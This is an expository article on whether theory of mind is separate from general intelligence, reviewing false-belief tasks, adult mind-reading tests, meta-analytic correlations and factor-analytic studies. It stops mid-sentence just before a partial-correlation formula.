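# Theory of mind and general intelligence: do smarter agents model others better?

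## The two abilities and what it means to call them separate

Theory of mind (ToM) is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. General intelligence (*g*) is what people's scores on very different mental tests have in common, since those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. A negotiator who guesses the lowest offer the other side will accept seems to need both. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether the two rise together or theory of mind is partly a separate ability.

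Researchers now ask the same question about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

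### Theory of mind

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff's (1978) research on a chimpanzee. They proposed that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because we cannot observe mental states directly, and because inferred mental states can be used to predict what someone will do.

The subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched four thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get at bananas that were out of reach overhead, outside the bars, or behind a box. The trainer froze the last five seconds of each tape, gave Sarah two photographs and left the room. One photograph showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem in which the man had to unload heavy cement blocks from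 a box before moving it.

Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that Sarah understood what the man wanted and assumed that he knew how to get it. They admitted that the experiment could not exclude other explanations. Sarah had often reached for things herself, so she might have been completing a familiar sequence. Or she might have put herself in the man's place and chosen what she would have done. In that last case, she credits him with a purpose but infers nothing about what he knows, and her choices should stay the same whoever the actor is. People who predict others by consulting only their own knowledge and habits will likewise do badly with anyone unlike themselves. They will make egocentric errors, which means attributing one's own knowledge, beliefs or way of reasoning to someone who does not share it.

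Premack and Woodruff, who introduced the term "theory of mind", asked whether a chimpanzee makes inferences about mental states, and left for later whether those inferences are accurate. They also raised the question of separateness, because they planned to show the tapes to children with and without intellectual disabilities, partly to find out whether some children lack this kind of inference in particular.

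### False beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

Sarah's test had a weakness that later researchers tried to fix. If a character's beliefs are true, a participant can predict the character's behaviour by looking at the world, without considering the character's mind. Bloom and German (2000) explain that testing predictions about someone with a false belief avoids this problem. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a task for children in 1983, and two years later Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues simplified it into the Sally-Anne task, which is now the standard version.

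The experimenter acts out a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look for her marble. The correct answer is the basket. Leslie (2000) points out that to predict this, the child must consider both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic* (Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya, 2015) reports that most typically developing children over four answer correctly, while younger ones name the box, where they know the marble is. A meta-analysis cited in the paper, covering 178 studies and more than 4,000 children, found much the same pattern across countries and variations of the task.

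A child who understands false belief may still fail the task because, as Bloom and German note, it is difficult and also requires following what two characters do. The Transmitter's commentary *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik devised in 1990. Sally puts a ball in the basket and takes a Polaroid photograph, and then Anne moves the ball to the box. Before seeing the photograph, the child has to say where the ball will be in it. Like Sally's belief, the photograph is out of date, but the child can answer without thinking about anyone's mind. A child who answers correctly about the photograph but not about Sally's belief probably has trouble with beliefs, not just with following a story.

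A small change to the plot produces a second-order task, which tests understanding of a belief about a belief. In the version that Blackburn and colleagues mention, Sally peeks through the keyhole while she is out and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne does not know this. The experimenter asks where Anne thinks that Sally thinks the marble is. The answer is still the basket, although Sally now knows that the marble has been moved. Children typically pass such tasks between the ages of five and seven.

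In the standard story, the marble's real location and Sally's actual belief are both "the box", so a child who gives that answer could be naming either one. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, used stories with a third location. In one, Ayla moves her brother Murat's chocolate from a drawer to a toy box, and Murat secretly watches her through the window. Later their mother moves it to the TV stand when neither child is there. Children are then asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look. The correct answer is "the drawer", while "the toy box" is what Murat actually believes and "the TV stand" is where the chocolate really is. Only 17% of the answers from 72 five- and six-year-olds were correct, but 65% of the wrong ones matched the character's actual belief and 29% matched reality. Most of the children who failed were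 therefore reasoning about a character's belief, one level short of what the question required. The finding is not secure, because in earlier preliminary results from another group, about 60% of answers matched reality.

Researchers also disagree about why the second level comes later. Some think children need a new concept, that beliefs can be about beliefs, while others think children only need more memory and language to follow a longer story. If the second group is right, the step from first to second order depends a good deal on abilities that aren't specific to understanding minds.

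### Tests for adults

Healthy adults find the Sally-Anne task trivial, so it cannot rank them. Psychologists have built harder tests, which differ considerably in what they require.

The most familiar test is Reading the Mind in the Eyes (the Eyes Test, or RMET). Its first version, from 1997, distinguished adults with Asperger syndrome or high-functioning autism from a control group but had several statistical weaknesses, so Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues reworked it in *The “Reading the Mind in the Eyes” Test Revised Version* (2001). The revised test has 36 photographs of the eye region of a face, each with four words, and the participant picks the word that fits best. *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* (Navarro, Goring and Conway, 2021) gives one set of choices as "sad, contemplative, scared, depressed". A participant who does not know what "contemplative"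 means is at a disadvantage, however well they read faces.

Other tests use stories. In the Short Stories Questionnaire, some stories contain a socially awkward moment, such as one character wrongly assuming another's age. The participant says what the characters felt or thought, and answers control questions that check basic comprehension of the story. In Francesca Happé's Strange Stories, the participant explains why a character said something that is not literally true or not meant straightforwardly. In the item called Double Bluff, soldiers capture an enemy and ask where his army's tanks are. He knows they expect him to lie, so he tells the truth, and they look in the wrong place. *Theory of Mind, Personal Epistemology, and Science Learning*, a study of 63 pupils in Athens, treats this story as a third-order task, one level beyond Anne's belief about Sally's belief.

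The Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition (MASC) is closer to everyday life. Participants watch a short film about four people at a dinner party that stops repeatedly for questions. For example, a man at the door might compliment a woman on her hair, and participants would choose what she is feeling. The wrong options include interpretations that miss her feelings altogether and ones that read too much into the scene, so the score can distinguish people who underinterpret from those who overinterpret.

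In the director task, the participant follows instructions from a "director" on the opposite side of a set of shelves. Some compartments have a back panel that blocks the director's view. Suppose there are three candles, and the smallest is in a blocked compartment. When the director asks for the small candle, the director must mean the smaller of the two visible from both sides. A participant who reaches for the smallest of all three has made an egocentric error, even though they could readily say which compartments the director can see. Applied theory of mind means using a correct attribution to predict, coordinate or act, as opposed to answering a question about it.

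### General intelligence

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. At 1, a plot of one set against the other is a rising straight line, and at 0 it has no upward or downward trend. Squaring the correlation gives how much of the variation in one score the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25%.

Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that scores on mental tests all correlate positively, however different the tests look. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that the finding has held up firmly. John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies, including some by researchers who had denied that a general factor existed, and found one in every study. This factor, called *g*, accounted for around 40% of people's differences in performance, sometimes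 more. It does not depend much on the choice of tests. When a large sample takes two different, varied sets of tests, the two resulting factors correlate highly.

Other factors account for the remaining sixty percent. Tests with similar content, such as two tests of memory, correlate more strongly with each other than with the rest, and each test also measures something specific to it. Deary and colleagues describe a hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad domains below it and individual tests at the bottom. A person can score well because of high *g*, strength in the domain, skill at that particular test, or an unusually good performance that day.

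Within this structure, psychologists distinguish fluid from crystallised intelligence. Fluid intelligence is reasoning with new material. Its best-known measure is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which participants work out the rule behind an abstract pattern to find the missing piece. Crystallised intelligence is the recall of what one has learned, as in tests of vocabulary and general knowledge. For AI models, the nearest counterpart of *g* is general capability, a model's overall level across varied benchmarks, though general capability in models and *g* in people may well have quite different causes.

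### Does *g* cause anything?

Everyone in the field accepts the positive correlations, but their cause is unknown. In Spearman's view, *g* is a real general ability that contributes to performance on every test. On this view, a person's score is their *g* multiplied by the test's loading (how strongly the test depends on *g*), plus a part specific to the test. If *g* and the scores are standardized and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.63 each should therefore correlate at about 0.40.

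Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind consisted of 100 unrelated processes of equal importance, and each test drew on 40 of them at random. Two tests would then share 16 processes on average, and their scores would correlate at 16/40, or 0.40 again. A statistician analysing many such tests would find a common factor accounting for roughly 40% of the differences in scores, though no single ability had produced it. We therefore cannot tell from the correlations alone which of the two accounts is right.

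Process overlap theory is a modern relative of Thomson's idea, and Navarro and colleagues apply it to theory of mind. According to the theory, every test draws on several processes. Some, especially those that control attention, are general and are used in a wide range of tests. Others are specific to domains such as language or spatial thinking. *g* then summarizes performance but doesn't cause it, just as a price index tracks prices but doesn't raise them.

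Following a false-belief story takes working memory, self-control and language, as well as an idea of what a belief is. If *g* is a cause, raising it should raise ToM scores to the extent that they depend on it. If *g* is a summary, the effect on ToM scores depends on which process improved. Better spatial skills would raise a person's overall intelligence score without helping them understand what Sally believes. A correlation between an intelligence test and a ToM test would also depend on what the two tests share.

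### Three senses of "separate"

People who call theory of mind separate from intelligence may be making any of three claims.

One claim is that scores on the two abilities vary independently. If this were true and a company gave all its employees a matrices test and a film test like the MASC, the top tenth on matrices would be spread evenly across the film ranking. Real results usually fall somewhere between no relation and a perfect one. Random error in the tests also weakens correlations, so even two tests of the same ability would not agree perfectly.

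Two abilities can also be called separate if a person can lose one and keep the other. For example, an accountant who has had a stroke might do her clients' books as quickly as before and solve the same puzzles, but take ironic remarks literally and fail to see why a colleague would hide bad news. Neuropsychologists call this a dissociation. A single case is not conclusive, because a mild general decline might show only on whichever test is harder. A second patient with the opposite pattern largely rules out that explanation.

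The remaining claim is that improving one ability does not improve the other. For example, a school might give one class a year of logic puzzles. The pupils' reasoning scores would go up, but they would understand the characters in a story no better than a similar class that had no puzzles.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Arm strength and leg strength correlate, since large and fit people tend to have more of both, yet a broken leg doesn't weaken the arms and pull-ups do little for the legs. Here selective loss and separate improvement both occur without independent scores. Darts and the violin could show independent scores and separate improvement without selective loss. Suppose that skill at one is unrelated to skill at the other among healthy adults, and that practising one does not help with the other. Both still need a steady hand, so if a tremor were the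 only illness that ever affected either skill, nobody would lose one and keep the other.

Listening and reading follow a different pattern. A person who goes deaf can still read, so one ability can be lost without the other. But people with large vocabularies tend to do well at both, and learning words by ear helps with reading. Two abilities can also improve together even if their scores are uncorrelated. Suppose preparing for either of two unrelated tests teaches everyone to manage their time, which adds five points to their scores on both. Practice for each test would then help with the other, while the correlation stayed at zero.

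One of the three claims can be true while another is false, because they concern different things. A correlation depends on how the people in a sample differ, a selective loss shows what each ability needs in order to work, and a training result depends on what the practice changed. If everyone in the sample has a process to the same degree, that process adds nothing to the correlation, even if both abilities require it.

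Two abilities that correlate across people don't necessarily change together. Vocabulary and abstract reasoning correlate positively, but Deary and colleagues report that average vocabulary stays fairly stable from young adulthood into old age while average performance on tests like Raven's declines. Similarly, even if people who reason well tend to understand others well, training a model to reason better may not make it understand people better. The first claim is about differences between people and the second is about the effect of training, so the second needs its own evidence.

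## How far intelligence scores predict mind-reading scores in adults

To find out whether intelligence and theory of mind vary independently, researchers give the same people a test of each and correlate the scores. Psychologists have done this with adults for about a century, although it took them a long time to build tests of understanding people that measured more than reading ability. The correlation is nearly always positive but small, around 0.2.

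### The search for a social intelligence

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that people have a social intelligence distinct from the abstract intelligence that ordinary tests measure. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test, an early attempt by others to measure social intelligence, appeared in 1926. In the later Chapin Social Insight Test, participants read about a social situation and chose the most insightful of four interpretations.

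In 1937, Thorndike's son Robert and his colleague Stein analysed the Washington test scores of 500 people who had also taken tests of vocabulary, reading comprehension and arithmetic. They could not show that the test measured anything other than abstract intelligence, particularly verbal ability. By 1960, the psychological testing expert Lee Cronbach had concluded that "this line of approach is fruitless". Frank Landy's *History, Her Story* describes the research from 1920 to the early 1960s as a "largely mindless empirical search" for anything that correlated with the 1926 test.

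Murphy and Hall (2011), in *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity*, suggest that the failure arose because the early tests required people to reason about typical or appropriate behaviour, which is much the same task as an ordinary reasoning test.

Later data support the critics. *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* (Bryan and Mayer, 2021) pooled 87 studies published between 1930 and 2020. Tests of social intelligence correlated with one another at 0.33 on average, and with tests of vocabulary and comprehension at 0.38. If the social tests measured one distinct ability, they should correlate more with one another than with vocabulary tests. In a 1930 study of 646 people, the correlation between the Washington test and reading comprehension was 0.78, corrected for random error in the tests.

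From the 1980s, researchers instead asked people to judge faces, voices and short films. Most of the modern evidence comes from such tests.

### What the pooled studies show

When Baron-Cohen and colleagues revised the Eyes Test in 2001, they found no significant correlation with intelligence (0.09) and described the test as independent of intelligence. Other researchers repeated this claim as fact. Baker, Peterson and colleagues checked it in *Eyes and IQ* (2014) with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies and gives more weight to more precise ones.

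When Baker and colleagues gathered their data, more than 250 studies had used the Eyes Test, but only 55 had also measured intelligence, and 22 of those had published the correlation. Baker and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind the rest and obtained data for another 29. The combined data contained 77 correlations from 3,583 people, with an average of 0.24 and a confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.29. Baker and colleagues found no sign of publication bias. Few of the original studies were about intelligence, so the researchers had little reason to hide a weak correlation with it.

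The 77 correlations ranged from −0.34, in a group of six men, to 0.80, in a group of twenty relatives of people with schizophrenia. Of these, 52 were too imprecise to rule out a correlation of zero. The average group had 47 people, and a study of that size will fail to detect a true correlation of 0.24 nearly two-thirds of the time. A researcher with one such sample could easily conclude that performance on the Eyes Test was unrelated to intelligence.

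Thirty-five of the 77 groups were people with clinical conditions such as autism or schizophrenia, and eleven were children. Neither difference seems to matter much, because the average correlation was 0.26 in clinical groups and 0.22 in the others, and 0.22 in children and 0.24 in adults.

The choice of intelligence test made more difference. The Wechsler tests, the best-known family of IQ tests, correlated with the Eyes Test at 0.15, while all other intelligence tests correlated with it at 0.32. Baker and colleagues could not explain the gap. The Wechsler studies included more clinical groups, but clinical groups did not have lower correlations overall, so that is probably not the reason.

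Murphy and Hall had already reached a similar figure with different tests. They collected studies in which people judged strangers' emotions, intentions or personality from photographs, recordings or video. Their analysis did not include the Eyes Test, clinical groups or anyone below high-school age. Across 38 samples and 2,988 people, the average correlation with intelligence was 0.19. It was 0.10 for the Profile of Nonverbal Sensitivity, in which participants watch or listen to short clips of one woman and choose between two descriptions of what she is doing or feeling. For the other tests it was 0.21.

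Murphy and Hall later joined Schlegel, Palese and colleagues in a larger study, *A meta-analysis of the relationship between emotion recognition ability and intelligence* (2020), which analysed 471 correlations from 133 samples and again found an average of 0.19. Vocabulary, fluid reasoning, spatial ability, memory and mental speed all gave similar results, while measures of academic achievement such as SAT scores had no relation to recognising emotions. The correlation was higher in older samples, perhaps because intelligent people learn more from years of dealing with others, as Murphy and Hall had suggested. Another possible reason is that ageing lowers both scores more in some people than in others.

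Bryan and Mayer compared wider groups of abilities. They classed tests of emotional, social and "personal" intelligence (understanding personality) as people-centred, tests of numerical, spatial and abstract reasoning (including Raven's matrices) as thing-centred, and tests of vocabulary and reading as mixed. The table gives their average correlations, corrected for random error in the tests.

| Pair of abilities | Average correlation |
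|---|---|
| Thing-centred with thing-centred | 0.74 |
| People-centred with people-centred | 0.43 |
| People-centred with mixed | 0.36 |
| People-centred with thing-centred | 0.29 |

Without the correction, the last figure would be about 0.21, in line with the other meta-analyses. Someone good at one kind of abstract puzzle is very likely to be good at another, but much less likely to be good at understanding people. Scores on different tests of understanding people also correlate only moderately with one another. The correlations may be weaker still among tests of theory of mind specifically. In *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024) gave several of these tests to 207 young adults and found mostly very weak associations between them.

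These results rule out complete independence between intelligence and mind-reading, but they are mainly about recognising emotions and much less about working out beliefs. Baker and colleagues list some results for tests that use stories. Among healthy adults, scores on Happé's Strange Stories correlated with intelligence at 0.18 in one study and 0.22 in another, and scores on a test of recognising social blunders correlated at 0.24. The correlations for two false-belief tasks were 0.34 and 0.40. The samples were small, so these figures show only that the link with intelligence is probably no weaker for beliefs than for emotions, and it may well be stronger.

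### What a correlation of 0.24 means

Squaring the correlation of 0.24 gives 0.058, so intelligence accounts for about 6% of the differences in Eyes Test scores. For a correlation of 0.19, the figure is just under 4%. The remainder includes skill at reading minds, but also luck, mood and anything else that affects a score.

The company in the previous section gives its employees a matrices test and a film test. If the scores were unrelated, 10% of those in the top tenth on matrices would also be in the top tenth on the film test. With a correlation of 0.24, about 19% would be. If the company picked the top tenth on matrices, it would find nearly twice as many of its best judges of people as by picking at random, but about four out of five of its picks would not be among the best.

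Another way to express the correlation is to pick two people at random and ask how often the more intelligent one also does better on the theory-of-mind test. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and are related in the usual way (a bivariate normal distribution), the probability is:

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from geometry. Subtracting one person's two scores from the other's gives a difference in intelligence and a difference in theory of mind, which have the same correlation, r, as the scores themselves. These differences can be plotted as a point on a plane and rescaled so that the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The more intelligent person is also the better mind-reader when the point falls in either of two opposite wedges, each covering 90 degrees plus the angle whose sine is r. For r = 0.24, that angle is 13.9 degrees, so the wedges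 together cover about 208 of the 360 degrees, or 58%.

| Correlation | Share of differences accounted for | How often the more intelligent of two people scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.19 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.24 | 6% | 58% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 67% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Choosing the person with the higher IQ identifies the better scorer on a mind-reading test 56 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This gain is still useful over many decisions. An employer who chose the applicant with the higher IQ from each of a thousand pairs would pick the better scorer on the Eyes Test about 580 times.

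Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) pooled studies of chess players and found that chess skill, too, correlated with fluid reasoning at 0.24. Good reasoners tend to play somewhat better chess, but the correlation is too weak to identify strong players from their scores on a matrices test.

### Does vocabulary inflate the figures?

People with high IQs tend to know more words, which could help them with Eyes Test options such as "skeptical", "indifferent", "embarrassed" and "dispirited".

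Peterson and Miller (2012), in *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences*, tested 42 American college students. Eyes Test scores correlated with vocabulary at 0.49, even though the students could consult a glossary of all the answer words. The correlation with matrix reasoning was only 0.18, which was not statistically significant, and the correlation with memory for faces was 0.01. Based on these results, the Eyes Test seems to largely measure vocabulary.

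A sample of 42 is small, though, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. Larger analyses have found correlations near the bottom of that range. In *Sty in the Mind's Eye*, a meta-analysis of 61 studies and 8,611 people, Kittel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between the Eyes Test and vocabulary. Baker and colleagues expected verbal ability to matter more than non-verbal ability but found no difference, with average correlations of 0.24 for verbal tests and 0.25 for non-verbal ones.

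The non-verbal result is hard to explain by word knowledge alone. If intelligent people did better on the Eyes Test only because they knew more words, people who are good at matrices would have an advantage only to the extent that they also had large vocabularies. Bryan and Mayer put the correlation between thing-centred tests and tests of vocabulary and reading at 0.43. Multiplying this by 0.24, the correlation between verbal ability and the Eyes Test, gives an expected correlation of about 0.10 between non-verbal ability and the Eyes Test. The actual figure is more than twice as high, and for Raven's matrices alone it is 0.33. Peterson and Miller suspected that verbal reasoning and working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once, also link intelligence to the Eyes Test.

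Taking more care may also raise scores. Baker and colleagues cite an experiment with 86 people in which those who spent longer on each photograph scored higher. Someone who considers all four words before choosing will probably also consider all the options in an IQ test question.

Vocabulary remains a problem when using the Eyes Test to measure theory of mind. Kittel and colleagues found that the Eyes Test correlated with other theory-of-mind tests at 0.29, hardly more than with vocabulary. It correlated slightly more with emotion-perception tests, at 0.33, and they concluded that it measures emotion perception better than it measures theory of mind.

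Some published correlations are also too high because researchers often put patients and healthy volunteers into one sample. Patients with schizophrenia, for example, tend to score lower on both kinds of test, so the combined group shows a correlation even if neither group does on its own. One study in Baker and colleagues' collection combined 15 patients with 32 healthy people and reported a correlation of 0.65. Such results have limited influence on the overall average, since groups without a clinical condition still gave a correlation of 0.22.

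### What makes the figures too low

Theory-of-mind tests contain a lot of random error, which lowers their correlations with intelligence scores. Psychologists measure a test's reliability, or how consistently it ranks people, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kittel and colleagues put the Eyes Test at 0.73, which is acceptable for research but well below a good IQ test. Tests of social intelligence averaged 0.63 in Bryan and Mayer's collection, and the worst scored 0.10. In *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*, Tsui, Wong and colleagues (2024) found that only two tests, the dinner-party film (MASC) and the test of social blunders, had satisfactory reliability across the groups they examined, and few studies had examined either test. As one would expect, Schlegel and colleagues found that the more reliable tests of recognising emotions correlated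 more strongly with intelligence.

Many tests are also too easy for healthy adults. *A multidimensional normative framework for fine-grained social cognition assessment with the BCS* reports scores for 129 adults aged 18 to 69 on a set of theory-of-mind stories. Every participant got the same score on the detection part, so those scores could not correlate with intelligence.

Relying on students also leads to underestimates. Of the 87 studies in Bryan and Mayer's collection, 58 used university students. Universities select for academic ability, so students differ less in intelligence than people in general, and this narrower range makes any correlation with intelligence smaller. Peterson and Miller's students had an average IQ of 105, close to the national average, but their scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 10 points, compared with 15 in the general population.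 Adjusting for the narrower spread raised the correlation between mind-reading and vocabulary scores from 0.49 to 0.64.

The same adjustment gives a rough idea of how strong the link could be. Bryan and Mayer's correlation of 0.29 between people-centred and thing-centred abilities is already corrected for unreliable tests. If every sample had been as narrow as Peterson and Miller's, which is unlikely, the correlation in the general population would be about 0.41. The more intelligent of two people would then be the better judge of others 64% of the time.

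## Whether theory of mind is one ability distinct from g

A weak correlation between an intelligence test and a theory-of-mind test could mean that the two abilities are separate, or that the theory-of-mind test mostly measures something else, such as familiarity with the answer words. Psychologists can't tell which explanation is right from one test of each ability, so they give people several tests of each and model what the tests have in common.

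### How a factor model works

A latent factor, such as *g*, is a variable that researchers cannot observe but infer from what several tests have in common. To look for a theory-of-mind factor, researchers give the same people several theory-of-mind tests, preferably at least three, and correlate every pair. Two tests of the same factor should correlate at the product of their loadings.

Suppose tests A and B correlate at 0.42, A and C at 0.35, and B and C at 0.30. Loadings of 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C reproduce all three correlations (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and so on). A's loading is the square root of the product of its two correlations divided by the correlation between B and C (√(0.42 × 0.35 / 0.30) = 0.7).

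If the same people also take intelligence tests, the model has two factors, which have a correlation of their own. A theory-of-mind test and an intelligence test should then correlate at:

loading of one test × correlation between the factors × loading of the other test

The two sets of tests measure the same ability if their factors correlate at nearly 1, and independent abilities if the correlation is nearly 0.

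A two-factor model can also fit the data poorly. With three tests of each ability, it has to reproduce 15 correlations using six loadings and one correlation between the factors. The comparative fit index measures how well the model does this, from 0 (no better than assuming all the tests are unrelated) to 1. Some researchers accept 0.90, while others want 0.95.

### A strong link with the factor, a weak one with the tests

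*General Intelligence (g), ACT Scores, and Theory of Mind* (Coyle, Elpers and colleagues, 2018) was the first study to apply such a model to *g* and theory of mind. It measured *g* with college students' scores on parts of the ACT, an American admissions test, and theory of mind with the Eyes Test and a short-story test. *g* correlated with the theory-of-mind factor at 0.65, but with each test at only about 0.34. The two tests correlated with each other at 0.27.

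The two figures are consistent, although the first seems to make theory of mind largely a matter of intelligence and the second seems to make it largely something else. The two tests correlate at 0.27, so if they have equal loadings, each loading must be √0.27, or 0.52. The model then predicts that *g* will correlate with each test at 0.65 × 0.52 = 0.34, which is what Coyle and colleagues found. *g* predicts much of what the two tests have in common, but they share only 7% of their variance (0.27 squared).

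Coyle and colleagues also removed *g* from each ACT score, which left differences such as being better at one subject than one's overall level would suggest. These remainders correlated with the theory-of-mind factor and tests at less than 0.06. They concluded that the relation between *g* and theory of mind was due to "not much more than *g*".

This claim is about the link between the two abilities. Navarro and colleagues restate it as a stronger claim, that people's differences in theory of mind are due to little more than *g*. The results contradict this stronger claim, because *g* explains only 42% of the differences on the theory-of-mind factor (0.65 squared). It leaves 58% of them unexplained, along with nearly 90% of the differences on each test.

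### Intelligence or language?

Navarro and colleagues mainly object that the link between *g* and theory of mind depends on language. They analysed 278 students who had taken both theory-of-mind tests and had ACT scores in mathematics, English and reading. Their data included Coyle and colleagues' data, so this was not an independent replication. A model like the original gave a similar result, with a link of 0.57.

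They then treated *g* as a summary of the three subtests instead of their cause, and estimated the weight of each one. English received the most weight and mathematics almost none. The link with theory of mind weakened when they left out English but did not change when they left out mathematics. They concluded that shared language skills probably account for the association.

The correlations themselves do not favour this explanation over Coyle's:

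| ACT subtest | With the Eyes Test | With the short stories |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Reading | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Mathematics | 0.20 | 0.24 |

English correlated at 0.68 with mathematics and 0.74 with reading, while mathematics and reading correlated at 0.56. By the square-root formula above, the loadings on *g* are 0.95 for English, 0.78 for reading and 0.72 for mathematics. English is therefore the best measure of *g* in this set, and if *g* were the only link, English would also correlate most strongly with theory of mind. Scaling down English's correlations with theory of mind in proportion to the loadings gives expected correlations for mathematics of 0.23 with the Eyes Test and 0.25 with the stories. The actual correlations are only slightly lower. Mathematics gets no weight because it adds nothing beyond English, which would be expected whether English measures language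 or *g*.

Intelligence tests that rely less on language are a better check on whether language explains the link between intelligence and theory of mind. *Measuring Individual Differences in Measures of Autism Spectrum Disorders* reports on 431 students at a Texas university who took a short test with four sections: letter and number series, matrices, rotating objects in three dimensions, and verbal reasoning. The *g* from these sections correlated with the Eyes Test at 0.27, close to the figure for ACT English. The meta-analysis by Baker and colleagues found no difference between the correlations for verbal and non-verbal tests. Language probably contributes to the link but cannot fully explain it.

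### Nine tests and no good model

Two theory-of-mind tests are too few to show whether theory of mind is one ability. Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, gave 203 American adults three tests each of theory of mind, fluid intelligence and crystallised intelligence. The theory-of-mind tests were the Eyes Test, a short-story test and the director task. The fluid tests were Raven's matrices, letter series and number series, and the crystallised tests covered synonyms, antonyms and general knowledge. She recruited the participants online, and their average age was 40, so the sample was more varied than the usual group of students.

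The director task was hard for many participants. When an object that only they could see also fitted the instruction, they chose correctly 59% of the time, compared with 94% without this conflict.

The three theory-of-mind tests correlated less strongly with one another, at 0.17 to 0.24, than with Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, at 0.32 to 0.41.

Navarro tried three models:

- A single factor for all nine tests fitted badly, with a comparative fit index of 0.73.
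- A model with two factors, one for the crystallised tests and one for the fluid and theory-of-mind tests together, reached 0.88.
- A model with a separate factor for each ability produced correlations above 1 between theory of mind and the other two factors, which is impossible. Navarro then changed the model so that the Eyes Test could load on fluid intelligence as well as theory of mind. This brought the index to 0.89, not significantly better than two factors.

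A rough calculation shows why a separate theory-of-mind factor caused problems. The average correlation was 0.20 among the theory-of-mind tests, 0.47 among the fluid tests, and 0.28 between the two groups. If loadings are equal within each group, the correlation between the factors is 0.28/√(0.20 × 0.47), or 0.91. When tests correlate this weakly with one another and at least as strongly with another group, small errors in those correlations can push the estimate above 1. With 203 people, a correlation of 0.20 in the sample could easily be 0.07 or 0.33 in the population.

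An exploratory analysis, which doesn't set the grouping of the tests in advance, also supported two factors, with theory of mind and fluid intelligence in the same one. When Navarro specified three factors, the Eyes Test and the director task stayed with the fluid intelligence tests, and the stories formed a factor almost by themselves.

Navarro nevertheless concludes that theory of mind is related to intelligence but separate from it. She was more cautious in her earlier dissertation on the same 203 adults, *Theory of Mind Measurements and Mechanisms* (Navarro Garcia, 2021). There she reported that the three-factor model did not fit adequately and that the tests were probably not measuring a single theory of mind. In *Weak Psychometric Properties in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Navarro Garcia and Conway (2021) wrote that such tests "largely overlap with other cognitive ability factors".

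### Correcting for unreliable tests

One defence of a separate theory of mind is that the tests would agree better if they contained less random error. Navarro's figures make it possible to check this. A reliability of 0.72 means that 72% of the differences in scores are consistent and 28% are random. The score then correlates with its own consistent part at √0.72, or 0.85. Random error in each test shrinks a correlation in this way, so dividing by both square roots estimates what it would be without the error:

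corrected correlation = r / √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Raven's matrices had a reliability of 0.81 and the Eyes Test 0.72, so correcting for unreliability raises their correlation from 0.41 to 0.41/√(0.81 × 0.72), or about 0.54. The short stories also had a reliability of 0.72, and the same correction raises their correlation with the Eyes Test from 0.24 to about 0.33. The director task was the least reliable, at 0.66.

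| Pair of tests | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms with antonyms | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Raven's with number series | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Raven's with Eyes Test | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Raven's with director task | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Raven's with short stories | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Eyes Test with short stories | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Director task with short stories | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Director task with Eyes Test | 0.17 | 0.25 |

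Random error therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement between theory-of-mind tests. Even after the correction, no two of them share more than 11% of their variance, and all three still correlate more strongly with Raven's than with one another. The corrected figures may be a little high, because Navarro calculated reliability from how well the items within a test agree. If the items measure several different things, this method underestimates reliability and makes the correction too large.

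### "Not separate from g" and "not a single thing"

Theory of mind could fail to be one distinct ability in two ways. It might be a single ability that is really just intelligence, or it might be several abilities that have little to do with one another. Both would produce a poor three-factor model, but they predict different correlations:

| If theory of mind is ... | Its tests correlate with one another ... | After removing *g*, they ... | Consistent differences that *g* does not explain |
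|---|---|---|---|
| one ability distinct from *g* | strongly | still correlate | large, and common to the tests |
| one ability, and the same as *g* | strongly | no longer correlate | small |
| several abilities | weakly | hardly correlate | large, and different for each test |

Navarro's results look most like the last row, and she is right that these tests measure more than reasoning. Raven's explains about 29% of the consistent differences on the Eyes Test (the square of the corrected correlation, 0.54), leaving about 71% unexplained. For the stories and the director task, it leaves about 81% unexplained.

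For theory of mind to be one separate ability, though, the tests would have to share some of what is left. A partial correlation measures this. For tests x and y, after removing whatever each shares with a third test z, it is:

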